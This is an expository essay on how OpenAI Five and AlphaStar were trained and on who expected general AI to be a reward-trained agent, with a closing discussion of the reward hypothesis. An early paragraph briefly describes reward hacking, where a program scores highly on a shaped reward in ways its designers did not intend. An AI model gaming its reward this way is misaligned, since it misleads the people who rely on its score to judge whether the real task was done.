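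To test whether the shaped reward was necessary, Berner and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that rewarded only the result of the game. The program still learned to beat a hand-written one consistently, though it needed much more experience. It reached a skill rating of 155, on a scale where random play scores 0, the hand-written program about 100, and the version that beat the world champions 254. In an earlier test on the one-against-one game, the program also learned without the shaped reward, but about ten times more slowly and to a lower final level. The shaped reward therefore mainly reduced the amount of experience needed, although neither test showed that a reward for winning alone could produce a champion.

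A shaped reward can also lead to reward hacking, in which a program scores highly in a way its designers did not intend. Even without reward hacking, a higher reward may not mean more wins. While fixing a fault, a member of the team happened to set 128 of the network's parameters to zero, and the program began winning about 55% of its games against the unchanged version. Berner and colleagues believe training had missed this improvement because it left the shaped reward about the same. A bug also gave heroes a large penalty for reaching level 25, and the program was already beating good amateur players when OpenAI discovered the bug.

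### Long horizons and the importance of scale

With a discount factor of $\gamma$, a reward $n$ steps away has half its full weight when $\gamma^n = 0.5$, so

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln \gamma}$$

A discount factor of $\gamma = 0.998$ gives a reward half-life of about 346 steps, or 46 seconds at 7.5 decisions per second. Raising it to $\gamma = 0.9997$ gives about 2,310 steps, or 308 seconds. OpenAI made this change during the training run it described in June 2018. The longest half-life in the original PPO experiments had been half a second.

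Even a half-life of five minutes is short compared with a whole game. At the start of a 45-minute game, the five points for winning have a weight of $0.9997^{20{,}000}$, or about 0.25%, so they are worth about 0.01. Early in the game, the program was therefore learning almost entirely from the intermediate rewards and the value function's estimates of future rewards. OpenAI later extended the half-life to nearly ten minutes. In a separate test, Berner and colleagues continued training an already skilled program with different horizons. Longer horizons made it win more often, with diminishing returns.

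Many researchers had believed that such long tasks would require new methods, such as hierarchical RL, which divides a task into subgoals and learns to achieve each one. OpenAI had chosen Dota 2 partly because it seemed out of reach for existing algorithms, and it hoped that working on the game would lead to better ones. OpenAI (2019) reported that it had expected to need sophisticated new ideas, but that "the fundamental improvement we needed for this problem was scale." Most of the research effort went into making training work at that scale.

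By April 2019, OpenAI Five had used 770 petaflop/s-days of computing to update its network. One petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations per second for a full day, so the total was about $6.7 \times 10^{22}$ operations. This total excludes the machines that played the games and chose the actions, and the updates made up about 30% of the cost. At its peak, OpenAI Five used 1,536 GPUs for the updates alone and learned from batches of almost three million time steps. Compared with AlphaGo, its batches were 50 to 150 times larger, its network was 20 times larger, and its training took 25 times longer.

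OpenAI Five experienced about 45,000 years of Dota in ten months. A person who plays ten hours a day for ten years accumulates about four years of play. OpenAI acknowledged that learning from so much experience can be impractical outside games and simulations, and said that reducing the amount needed was a next challenge.

### Training through changes to the game

The training run lasted from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019. During that time, the game's publisher, Valve, changed the rules several times, and OpenAI kept adding heroes, items and observations. Restarting training after every change would have been too expensive, so OpenAI developed a procedure it called surgery, which adapts the trained network to the new version of the game while preserving the network's skill.

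Adding an observation, such as the time until a certain creature appears, requires new connections in the network. Random starting values for these connections would disturb what the network has learned. OpenAI set them to zero, so the network initially played exactly as before, and training then increased them if the new information was useful. When OpenAI gave the network control over an action that a script had handled, it did so in a few training games at first and gradually in all of them.

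The team performed over twenty successful surgeries as the network grew from 43 million to almost 159 million parameters. One of the rule changes came eight days before the match against the world champions, too late to restart training.

Surgery also made training less efficient. After the project ended, OpenAI trained a new program from scratch on the final version of the game. This took two months and about 20% of the computing power used in the original run, and the new program won over 98% of its games against the old one. Berner and colleagues note that they could not have started this way, because they developed the final design during the longer run.

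### The matches against professionals

OpenAI Five's results against strong human teams were as follows:

| Date | Opponent | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | 2 | 1 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1 | 2 |
| 22 August 2018 | paiN Gaming | 0 | 1 |
| 23 August 2018 | Team of Chinese veterans | 0 | 1 |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3 | 0 |
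| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | 4 | 0 |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | 3 | 0 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG | 2 | 0 |

In the first of these matches, OpenAI (2018) let the program's heroes for the third game be chosen by the audience, who deliberately picked a bad combination. The two defeats later that month were at The International, the Dota 2 world championship, in front of a large crowd. A few days earlier, OpenAI had removed a special rule that gave each team several couriers instead of the usual one. OpenAI did not blame this change for the defeats and said the program needed more training, fewer bugs and fewer scripted parts.

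All five games that OpenAI Five lost in 2018 lasted more than 35 minutes. This fits Berner and colleagues' description of how the program played earlier in training. It started large group fights early in each game, which brought quick wins if they succeeded, but it couldn't recover once it fell behind. Later versions still fought in groups, but when they were losing they avoided fights and collected resources.

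After The International, OpenAI continued the same training run until it had used eight times as much computing power. In April 2019 the program beat OG, the reigning world champions, in two games lasting 38 and 21 minutes, becoming the first AI system to defeat the world champions of an esport. The machine learning researcher Alex Irpan (2019) pointed out that one ranking placed OG only eleventh at the time. He didn't think this mattered much, since the program had also beaten other professional teams and could have improved with more training.

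The restrictions on the match were more important. Both teams chose from 17 of the game's 117 heroes and could not use items that let a player control several units at once. OpenAI found that early training was only about 20% slower with 80 heroes than with 17. But when it trained the program on up to 25 heroes for several weeks, the program's play with the added heroes reached only about the 95th percentile of human players before the match. It is therefore unclear how much more training the full game would have required.

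The program's speed was less of an issue than a year earlier. Its average reaction time was 217 milliseconds, compared with 80 in June 2018 and about 250 for a person in a simple visual test. It still saw all the available information at every step, while people have to click through menus and move around the map to find it.

### How human teams beat OpenAI Five in public

A few days after the OG match, OpenAI let anyone play against OpenAI Five online to see whether people could find a strategy that reliably beat it, as they had with OpenAI's one-on-one program. From 18 to 21 April, OpenAI Five played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and won 7,215 of them, or 99.4%. The wins include 3,140 games that the human players abandoned. Without them, it won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or about 99.0%.

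Twenty-nine teams, mostly made up of very good players, won the other 42 games. According to GamesBeat, the 115 people who beat the program had an average rating of 6,500, while OpenAI had placed 5,500 in the 99th percentile. The first team to win was Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand. ONE Esports reports that its win took 45 minutes, which was longer than either game against OG and about as long as the program's defeats the year before.

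Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) adds that a single team won ten of the 42 games the program lost. A team is unlikely to do this by luck against a program that wins 99% of the time, so these players had probably found a weakness they could exploit repeatedly. The program had beaten OG, an excellent team, but OG had only two games to understand it. The public games showed that a few teams could learn to beat it with more practice.

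### AlphaStar: human replays before reinforcement learning

DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to predict what people did in a public collection of anonymous StarCraft II replays. Imitation alone made the program better than 84% of human players. DeepMind then used RL to improve it further.

AlphaStar started by learning from people because new strategies are hard to discover. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a program that has learned to fight well with ground units. To switch to aircraft, it has to construct the right buildings, produce the aircraft and control them skilfully. At first it will do this badly and lose more games, so the training signal pushes it back to ground units. Random exploration is very unlikely to produce the required sequence of thousands of correct steps.

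Human data remained important during the RL stage. In some games, DeepMind gave the program a summary of a strategy from a human replay, such as the order in which the player constructed buildings, and rewarded it for following that strategy. In other games, the program could choose its own strategy. DeepMind also penalized the program whenever its action probabilities differed from those of the imitation network, which discouraged it from abandoning human ways of playing too quickly. A version trained without any human data was much weaker.

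### Why self-play cycles, and how the league prevents it

AlphaZero improved steadily by playing against itself, but StarCraft II has strategies that beat each other in a circle. Suppose an early attack beats a player who spends everything on a bigger economy, the bigger economy beats a player who spends heavily on defence, and a strong defence beats the early attack. A program that starts with the early attack and plays only against itself will learn to defend, then to exploit the defence with a bigger economy, and then to beat that economy with the early attack. The program appears to be improving because each version beats the one before, but after three rounds it has returned to its original strategy.

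One solution is fictitious self-play, in which the program learns to beat an equal mixture of all its earlier versions. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, this mixture approaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each option a third of the time.

Playing every earlier version equally often wastes many games on opponents that the program can already beat easily. AlphaStar instead played difficult opponents more often. If three earlier versions beat the current program in 60%, 30% and 10% of their games, it would play them in those proportions. It also played some games against the current main agents, because programs learn quickly from ordinary self-play.

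DeepMind called the whole collection of opponents the league. It contained three types of agent:

- **Main agents** were the ones DeepMind wanted to make strong. They had to beat everyone in the league, including earlier versions of themselves.
- **Main exploiters** played only against the current main agents. Their purpose was to find weaknesses, even with a strategy that would fail against anyone else.
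- **League exploiters** looked for weaknesses that the whole league shared.

DeepMind regularly added frozen copies of the agents to the league. If an exploiter found an attack the main agent could not stop, the main agent kept playing against copies of that exploiter until it learned a defence. DeepMind also periodically reset the exploiters to the imitation network so that they would look for new weaknesses.

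In DeepMind's tests, agents trained by ordinary self-play earned high ratings but forgot how to beat some of their earlier opponents. The final league had three main agents, one for each race, with three main exploiters and six league exploiters. Each of these twelve agents trained for 44 days on 32 TPUs, and the league eventually contained almost 900 different players. The main exploiters became less successful over time, which suggests that the main agents had fewer weaknesses left to find.

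### The first matches and the dispute over speed

On 24 January 2019, DeepMind announced that an earlier version of AlphaStar had beaten two professional players in December 2018. Packt Hub reported that it beat Dario Wünsch (TLO) 5–0 and Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa) 5–0. TLO did not specialize in Protoss, the race he had to play.

Many players objected to the match conditions. AlphaStar did not average an unusually high number of actions per minute, but critics argued that it could act much faster and more precisely than a person during important battles. A win that comes from controlling every soldier individually is little evidence of good strategy. Some earlier StarCraft programs had relied on tens of thousands of actions per minute, according to Nature Asia.

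The other objection was that the December agents did not use a camera. A human player sees one part of the map in detail and has to move the view to see another, while the agents received information about all visible units. *Replays of Nature paper version* (2019) explains that DeepMind had to add artificial camera movements to the recordings it published so that viewers could follow the games.

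For the live match on 24 January, DeepMind used a new agent that had to control the camera, and MaNa beat it. This suggested that the earlier interface had helped AlphaStar, but one game against a different agent could not show how much.

DeepMind then made the conditions stricter. The final AlphaStar used a camera view, had delays comparable to a person's, and had a limit on its actions that kept its peak rate well below human players'. A professional player approved these conditions. In later tests, Vinyals and colleagues found that raising the limit made the trained program slightly weaker. They suggest it may have spent more of its training perfecting control of individual units and less learning different strategies. Speed is therefore a less convincing explanation for the final results, though how much it contributed to the December victories remains unclear.

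### The Grandmaster result

*Nature* published the final results in October 2019. AlphaStar had played anonymously on Battle.net, the official online service, which chose the maps and opponents. AlphaStar's ratings of 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg placed it above 99.8% of ranked players and in Grandmaster, the highest league, for all three races. DeepMind described it as the first AI to reach the top league of a widely popular esport without restrictions on the game.

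The ratings also show how much RL contributed. The version trained only on human replays had an average rating of 3,699. After 27 days in the league, the program was in the top 0.5% of players, and by the end of training it was in the top 0.15%.

Many Grandmaster players are below the level of a world champion, and DeepMind did not arrange a championship match for the final version of AlphaStar. The games were also anonymous, so opponents could not prepare for AlphaStar or play it repeatedly to find its weaknesses. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation did not directly measure how it would perform against opponents who could. OpenAI Five had faced such opponents in its public games, although its training included nothing like AlphaStar's exploiters.

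### Human knowledge in the two systems

| | OpenAI Five | AlphaStar |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random parameters | Imitation of human replays |
| Reward | Winning, plus many intermediate rewards written by people | Winning, plus rewards in some games for following human strategies |
| Opponents in training | Current and earlier versions | A league with exploiters |
| Decisions made by scripts | Buying items, improving abilities, controlling the courier | None of the strategic decisions |
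| Game | 17 of 117 heroes, some items removed | Full game, all three races |
| Best result against people | Beat the world champions 2–0 | Above 99.8% of ranked players |

Both teams faced the problem that random play almost never leads to a good long-term strategy. OpenAI specified intermediate goals that good players pursue, such as collecting gold and destroying towers. DeepMind showed its program how people play. The clearest difference is that OpenAI wrote fixed schedules for buying items, while AlphaStar learned what order to construct buildings in with the help of statistics from human games.

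Neither program repeated what AlphaGo Zero had done in Go, because AlphaStar did not start from scratch and people wrote OpenAI Five's reward. OpenAI's experiment with a reward for winning alone came closest, but it stopped far below professional level.

Both groups expected their methods to work elsewhere. Vinyals and colleagues mention personal assistants, self-driving cars and robots, which also have to make decisions in real time with incomplete information. Berner and colleagues predict more narrowly that their methods can solve any zero-sum, continuous contest between two teams if hundreds of thousands of copies of the contest can run in parallel. OpenAI had already used the same training system to teach a robotic hand to turn a block, but all the training took place in simulation.

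## Who expected general AI to be a reward-trained agent

Between 2016 and 2019, several people at DeepMind, at OpenAI and in AI safety research came close to predicting that deep RL would lead to AGI, a much larger claim than that it would work for robots or self-driving cars. They didn't all mean the same thing. Some had chosen deep RL as the approach to work on. Others thought only that it might lead to AGI, and that this was reason enough to prepare. Very few gave a probability.

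### DeepMind: a goal and a method

David Silver equated general intelligence with RL plus deep learning on a slide that also stated the aim of "a single agent which can solve any human-level task". In his formula, RL defines the objective and deep learning provides the mechanism. The reasoning seems to be that any task can be expressed as collecting reward and a large enough network can learn whatever the task requires, so nothing else is needed. Silver gave no date or probability for achieving this aim.

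Silver was almost as direct in June 2016, when he described DeepMind's work for a general audience. He wrote that the company's goal was to create agents with performance and generality similar to those of humans. They would learn "solely from rewards or punishments", and from raw inputs such as images, without hand-designed features. This is a research programme more than a forecast. Silver clearly thought that RL was the right framework, but DeepMind could pursue its goal without claiming to know that RL would achieve it.

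Silver's description also simplified the systems DeepMind had at the time. He wrote that AlphaGo learned its two networks through self-play, but he left out the human games it had first learned from. DeepMind had no Go program that fitted the description until AlphaGo Zero, sixteen months later.

It is harder to find out how many of Silver's colleagues agreed with him. Richard Ngo (2026), in *What just happened?*, recalls that when he joined DeepMind in 2018, few people there thought seriously about AGI. Shane Legg, one of the founders, had recently set up a technical safety team and a secretive AGI team, and both had trouble recruiting. The AGI team was mostly engineers, because hardly any research scientists wanted to focus on AGI. It trained programs to control simulated bodies. For a while it was developing a large game world called Gaia, where agents would hunt and eat each other, in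 the hope that they would become intelligent much as animals had. Ngo doesn't think anything came of it.

According to Ngo, the few people at DeepMind who thought about AGI believed that an agent needed a body, real or simulated. The most senior scientists, especially Hassabis and Silver, had strong opinions about which algorithms would matter, and the company gave relatively little attention to OpenAI's first language models.

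Ngo is writing from memory, and his essay attacks safety researchers for speeding up AI. One of his main examples is Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind and pushed it to build large language models. That example is stronger if DeepMind had little interest in language before Irving arrived, so Ngo's account of its earlier interest calls for some caution. His argument depends less on the details about Gaia and the recruiting problems, and they fit what Silver was saying in public.

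### OpenAI: one agent for every game and website

OpenAI's founders also planned to build a general agent. In April 2016, OpenAI released Gym, a toolkit for developing and comparing RL algorithms on tasks ranging from simple control problems to Atari games. In June, Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman, Sam Altman and Elon Musk published OpenAI's technical goals. They wanted to measure progress by how well an agent could achieve what its user intended across many Gym environments, including games, robotics and language tasks (OpenAI, 2016).

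The projects the founders announced included a single agent that could solve a wide variety of games, a robot for basic housework, and an agent that could carry out a complex task described in ordinary language and ask for clarification if the description was ambiguous. They saw no promising algorithms yet for holding a conversation or following complicated instructions, and expected to have to develop new ones. They warned that "our current ideas will not be enough to achieve our long-term goal." They were therefore committed to agents, but didn't expect to reach AGI by scaling up the deep RL of 2016.

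In December OpenAI released a much larger training ground, described in *Universe* (2016). Universe let a program use a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen's pixels and operating a virtual keyboard and mouse. The first release had about a thousand environments, mostly small browser games and some commercial games such as Grand Theft Auto V. It also included 80 simple web tasks, from clicking a particular button to replying to a message in a simulated email program. In a more realistic task, the agent received the details of a flight and had to find it on a booking site.

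Each browser game stored its score differently, so OpenAI trained a neural network to read the score from the screen and used the score as the reward. At launch, only 100 of the 1,000 browser games had a reward function. The others could still be used to record human play, but they gave an RL agent no reward to learn from.

OpenAI wanted a single agent that could use its experience in Universe to master unfamiliar environments quickly, which it called "a major step towards general intelligence". Sutskever told MIT Technology Review that the most important product would be general-purpose algorithms that could be applied to robotics, language or anything else. Jack Clark (2016), who worked at OpenAI, wrote in *Issue 19* of his newsletter Import AI, on the day OpenAI released Universe, that the new strategic battleground was environments and computation rather than data, as was commonly believed.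 He took the amount of time the company had spent on Universe as a sign of this shift.

Of the projects of this period, Universe comes closest to the picture of AGI emerging from a large collection of games. But in its announcement, OpenAI complained that researchers usually started each deep RL agent from scratch and let it "twitch randomly through tens of millions of trials", after which the agent carried nothing over to the next task. OpenAI also classed AlphaGo as narrow AI, because nobody could explain the rules of a different board game to AlphaGo and expect it to play.

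OpenAI also recommended starting with imitation. People were easy to record because they could use the same screen, keyboard and mouse as the program, and OpenAI had found the recordings extremely useful for giving an agent a sensible policy before RL began. Imitation solved some web tasks in which RL had trouble finding any successful sequence of actions.

The early results were modest. One agent learned a sped-up version of Pong in an hour and scored +17 on a scale from −21 to +21, while people scored −11 because the game was so fast. OpenAI said it had deliberately made Universe as a whole too hard for existing techniques. It patterned Universe on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs on which the error rate of image-recognition programs had fallen from 28% in 2010 to 3% in 2016. OpenAI hoped that a hard enough set of tasks would lead researchers to the ideas they were missing.

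OpenAI's broader case for AGI didn't depend on RL either. In *The OpenAI Mission*, Greg Brockman argued that it was reasonable to start taking AGI seriously because deep learning had made steady progress in many fields since 2012 with a small set of simple tools. He added that it was hard to know how far away AGI was.

### Safety researchers: preparing for a possibility

Paul Christiano, who later joined OpenAI, gave the clearest argument for planning around RL. In November 2016 he introduced the idea of prosaic AGI, meaning an AGI that people build without discovering anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He put the chance of this at more than 10%. He expected that people would most likely use RL to train a superhuman prosaic AGI, because other methods, such as imitation, would need new ideas to exceed human performance.

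Christiano's forecast about RL therefore depended on prosaic AGI, which he presented as a possibility. He gave no figure for the second step. If it were 80%, and the chance of prosaic AGI were exactly 10%, the chance of getting a superhuman prosaic AGI through RL would be at most 8%. The 10% was only a lower bound, so the chance could have been much higher, but someone could accept his argument and still think that AGI would probably come some other way.

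Christiano focused on prosaic AGI, meaning AGI built without new ideas about intelligence, partly because researchers could start working on its safety with the methods they had. They could already write code that might conceivably become a superhuman RL system with enough computing power, but nobody could write code that would make such a system pursue human values. Even if AGI needed new ideas, it would probably still use many of the same techniques. Prosaic AGI was also more likely if AGI came soon, and Christiano guessed that an hour of safety research was worth about ten times as much if AI arrived within 15 years.

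The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, made a similar assumption that year. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, listed eight problems that would arise if future systems used algorithms "qualitatively similar to modern machine learning techniques". They cited Atari and AlphaGo as signs of progress, but also image-captioning programs and a program that learns new visual concepts from a single example.

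Only some of their eight problems were specific to RL. One was how to train an RL system so that its overseers could judge what it had done. Another was how to make a system imitate people reliably on difficult tasks. A third was how a classifier could detect that its training examples left the right answer open. Taylor and colleagues illustrated this with an old story about a network that seemed to tell Soviet tanks from American ones but had learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones.

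In *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk on the same agenda, MIRI called it "plausible" that AGI would share many qualities with existing machine learning, and asked how to make such systems behave as intended. MIRI was hedging, since it also had an older programme that sought a general theory of how to design reliable reasoning systems, and some of its researchers believed that making prosaic AGI safe was probably impossible without much deeper understanding.

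Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, drew a stronger conclusion from AlphaGo Zero, but on the different question of how suddenly AI would become powerful. He had argued about this for years with the economist Robin Hanson. As Yudkowsky remembered it, Hanson expected progress to depend on accumulated knowledge of each field and on specialised components from many companies, while he thought a better basic design could count for far more. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that the new program was evidence for his side because it had become stronger without centuries of human knowledge about Go, came from a single laboratory, and had a simpler design than earlier versions.

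Yudkowsky also stressed how fast Go programs had improved. In two years they had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to being far better than any human, without redesigning themselves, the mechanism he had emphasised in the debate. He admitted losing money betting against such fast progress. But he wrote that "AlphaGo clearly isn't a general AI" and that people do something that makes them much more general. He was using AlphaGo Zero as evidence about how fast AI might improve, and did not claim that AGI would be an agent of the same kind.

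Jan Leike, who led a safety team at DeepMind, said in the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (December 2019) that DQN and AlphaGo had convinced him that deep RL "was going somewhere". In 2012 he couldn't tell what AGI would look like, so he had chosen to work on theory. He wrote his doctoral thesis on AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal RL agent that no real computer could run.

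When the interviewer asked how likely deep RL was to scale up to AGI, Leike said he didn't think anyone really knew. He said deep learning had a convincing record of learning complicated functions, including one that played StarCraft. He added that, whatever the answer, safety researchers should take the possibility very seriously and plan for it.

He was more confident that people would build agents, because many of the problems they would want AGI to solve involve a series of decisions, such as which links to click and then what to write in an email. He thought that doing most of what a person can do with a mouse and keyboard was a clearly defined RL problem, except for the reward function. This is very close to the idea behind Universe, and his own team was working on the problem of the missing reward.

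### The people who expected language models

In the same interview, Leike contrasted his work with that of OpenAI and Ought, a non-profit research group. He said much of the discussion there centred on question-answering systems and on fine-tuning language models, which means training them further for a particular purpose. So by the end of 2019, someone planning for deep RL agents could see a serious alternative.

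Some people had considered this alternative much earlier. Christiano has since written that he expected agents built on language models to work well, citing his 2015 post. He says by 2017 he also expected RLHF to work with language models, though he acknowledges this was clearer in discussions inside OpenAI than in his published writing.

Even so, he admits to having overestimated RL. In 2018 and 2019 he thought the future would most likely look more like AlphaStar or AlphaZero, with RL using the large majority of the computing power. He said that, given how AI had developed by 2023, he had been wrong. This is consistent with his claim about language models, since a system can work with language and still get most of its training from reward. AlphaStar began by imitating people, so he wasn't necessarily expecting AGI to be trained from scratch.

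Christiano also reported forecasts he had shared in autumn 2018. He had given a 7.5% chance that by 2028 AI would transform the world through RL on short tasks (under about 5,000 words), with human feedback or other easily obtained signals as the reward. He gave another 7.5% chance that such models would be capable enough by 2028 but would need years more engineering to have that effect. He therefore gave a total of 15% to a route quite unlike AlphaZero's, and he believes almost nobody in machine learning would have put it that high.

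While OpenAI was training OpenAI Five with reinforcement learning, it also built GPT-1 and GPT-2, which learned by predicting text. Ngo attributes GPT-1 mainly to Alec Radford and to Sutskever, who had spoken enthusiastically about Universe two years earlier. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, led the push for larger versions, partly on the grounds that safety research needed a model that could discuss human values. Around 2018 he also wrote a long, unpublished document arguing that AI would progress mainly by applying more computing power to deep learning.

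Accounts of who supported this differ. Ngo understands that Irving supported it and Christiano opposed it. Sebastian Mallaby writes in *The Infinity Machine* that Christiano favoured aggressive scaling, but Christiano told Ngo that he hadn't supported scaling up GPT-2.

Leike's views may have been less tentative in private. Ngo remembers him arguing in a 2019 talk to DeepMind's safety team that AGI was about six years away, for reasons similar to Amodei's. Ngo recalls that almost nobody else at DeepMind except Legg was sympathetic. This is compatible with what Leike said in public, since a person can expect deep learning to produce AGI soon without knowing whether RL will be the main method.

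Hassabis was more sceptical of language. According to the passages from Mallaby that Ngo discusses, Hassabis thought a language model's usefulness was limited because its words had no connection to the physical world. Irving answered that text contains the knowledge of people who do have that connection. They disagreed about whether an agent has to learn about the world by acting in it, and DeepMind had assumed in its work on games that it does.

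### How well the later recollections fit

By the end of 2022 Leike was at OpenAI and had become more optimistic, partly because AI had developed in a direction that made it easier to align with human intentions. Leike (2022) wrote in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that, a few years earlier, the likely route to AGI had seemed to be deep RL agents that learned from scratch by playing many kinds of game and interacting with one another. Those agents would have learned to maximise simple scores, such as survival or winning, and would have known little about human values. He gave the same account in a 2023 interview and mentioned Universe as the kind of environment he had in mind.

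Much of this fits the documents. Universe was a wide range of games, and Gaia would have been a world of agents competing to survive. Silver had described agents that learned only from reward. Christiano also says that he expected RL to dominate, and his recollection deserves some extra weight because he reported this mistake while defending his record as a forecaster.

The words "from scratch" fit less well. They describe AlphaZero and Silver's stated ideal, but OpenAI presented Universe as an alternative to starting from scratch on every task and recommended human demonstrations as a first step. DeepMind then used human replays for AlphaStar, its most complex game system of the period.

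Leike's account also leaves out how much people were already thinking about language. In 2016, OpenAI made building an agent that understood instructions one of its main goals. In 2019, Ngo, Leike and a colleague at DeepMind worked on using imitation and human feedback to train virtual characters to follow instructions in ordinary language. They were still working in a game-like world, but they were not planning for an agent that learned only from its score.

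The accounts differ most on how certain people were. Leike's 2022 description makes deep RL sound like the expected route, but in 2019 he said that nobody knew whether it would work. He had a reason to draw a sharp contrast in 2022, because language models look more encouraging if the alternative was an agent that understood nothing about people. His 2019 answer is better evidence of what he believed at the time, though he was then devoting his career to the possibility that deep RL would succeed.

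A reward-trained agent seems to have been the default picture of AGI among the people planning for it, though some of them held this view only tentatively. They were a small group, mostly at two companies and one research institute, so their statements don't show what machine learning researchers in general expected. If Ngo is right about DeepMind, most of the people building game-playing agents there had no particular theory of how AGI would arrive.

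## The argument from games to general AI, premise by premise

The people who expected general AI to be a reward-trained agent, a system whose behaviour comes mainly from training on reward, seldom set out their reasoning in one place. Their statements fit together as an argument with four premises:

1. Intelligence is success at goals across many environments, and a reward can express any goal.
2. General methods with a lot of computing power do better than methods that rely on built-in human knowledge.
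3. An agent can learn most of what it needs to know from reward.
4. Skill gained in a simulator carries over to other situations.

If all four hold, a deep RL agent with enough computing power and a rich enough simulator should become generally intelligent.

### Goals as rewards

Three years before Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind, he and Marcus Hutter proposed a definition of intelligence that suits this argument well. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they compared definitions from psychology and found that most describe someone succeeding at something in surroundings they don't fully know. They proposed that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". By this standard Deep Blue was not very intelligent, because if someone changed the rules of chess, it would be useless until people reprogrammed it, while Kasparov would still be a formidable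 player.

An agent also has to find out what its goal is. Building the goal in would limit the agent to that one goal, and explaining it in words would require an agent that already understands language. Legg and Hutter therefore gave the agent a reward, and whoever controls the reward can make it depend on winning a game or solving a puzzle.

The formal measure adds up an agent's performance over every environment that a computer could simulate:

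$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward, at most 1, that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. An environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. This weighting follows Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. For example, most people expect 10 after 2, 4, 6, 8, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

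*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. Oddly, the weights would also make Dota 2 count for almost nothing, because its rules are so complicated that even a very compressed description would give it a weight close to zero. The measure is only theoretical, as *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) notes, and nobody can apply it directly to a real agent.

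The other half of the premise is the reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on RL. It holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) explain in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and every goal is a reward to maximise, then solving RL is sufficient for building AI.

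They also worked out when the hypothesis is true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles between them, and show that a suitable reward exists exactly when the preferences meet five conditions:

- **Completeness:** for any two options, one is at least as good as the other.
- **Transitivity:** preferences do not go round in a circle.
- **Independence:** someone who prefers an apple to a banana still does when a coin toss might replace either with chocolate.
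- **Continuity:** if an apple is better than a banana and a banana is better than chocolate, some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.
- **Temporal indifference:** adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a discount that depends only on that step.

The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice, and they guarantee that a number can measure how good each history is. The fifth lets the agent receive that number in instalments, each depending only on what has just happened. If $t$ is the first step and $h$ is the rest of the history, then

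$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Some ordinary goals fail these conditions. Suppose a taxi company wants the highest expected earnings among plans whose expected safety score is at least 0. Plan A earns 1 with a safety score of 0. Plan B earns 3 but has a score of −1, so the company prefers A. Plan C earns nothing and has a score of +1. Now suppose the company must choose between two gambles, a coin toss between A and C or a coin toss between B and C. The first has expected earnings of 0.5. The second has expected earnings of 1.5 and an expected safety score of 0, so the company prefers it. Preferring A to B but the gamble with B to the gamble with A violates independence, so no reward can represent the company's goal.

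Risk aversion causes a different problem. An agent that dislikes variation in its total reward may want a small reward after a large one and a large reward after a small one, so its best action depends on what it has already received. Bowling and colleagues point out that including the earlier reward in the observation solves this. The taxi company has no such fix, although one could reply that its rule states its goal poorly, since the rule lets a very safe trip offset a dangerous one.

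### "Reward is enough" and its critics

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Sutton and two DeepMind colleagues proposed that intelligence and all the abilities associated with it serve the maximisation of reward. This was bolder than the reward hypothesis, which is that a reward can express any goal. They claimed that pursuing almost any one reward, in a rich enough environment, would produce perception, language, social intelligence and the other abilities of intelligence.

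"Reward is enough" (2021) starts with the example of a squirrel that tries to avoid hunger. To do well, the squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, remember where it hid them and mislead other squirrels about where they are. It needs no separate objective for memory or bluffing, because avoiding hunger requires both. In the same way, an agent that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects might have to understand tides, invent machines or found a pebble-collecting company.

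AlphaZero is Silver and colleagues' main example of this in a machine. Earlier Go researchers had studied openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems and had great trouble combining them. AlphaZero learned only from the results of games and became good at all of them together. Silver and colleagues conjecture that powerful RL agents in environments as complex as the natural world would develop general intelligence. They do not guarantee how much experience this would take.

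TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called the thesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and complained that Silver and colleagues' paper repeats it instead of giving specific evidence. The criticism has some merit, because one can always invent a reward that a given behaviour maximises. Silver and colleagues acknowledge this but say they mean something stronger, that simple rewards will produce intelligence even when nobody designed them to. That claim could be false, so it isn't empty. But the step from Go to the natural world is enormous, and the paper supports it mostly with examples of what an animal or robot would presumably need.

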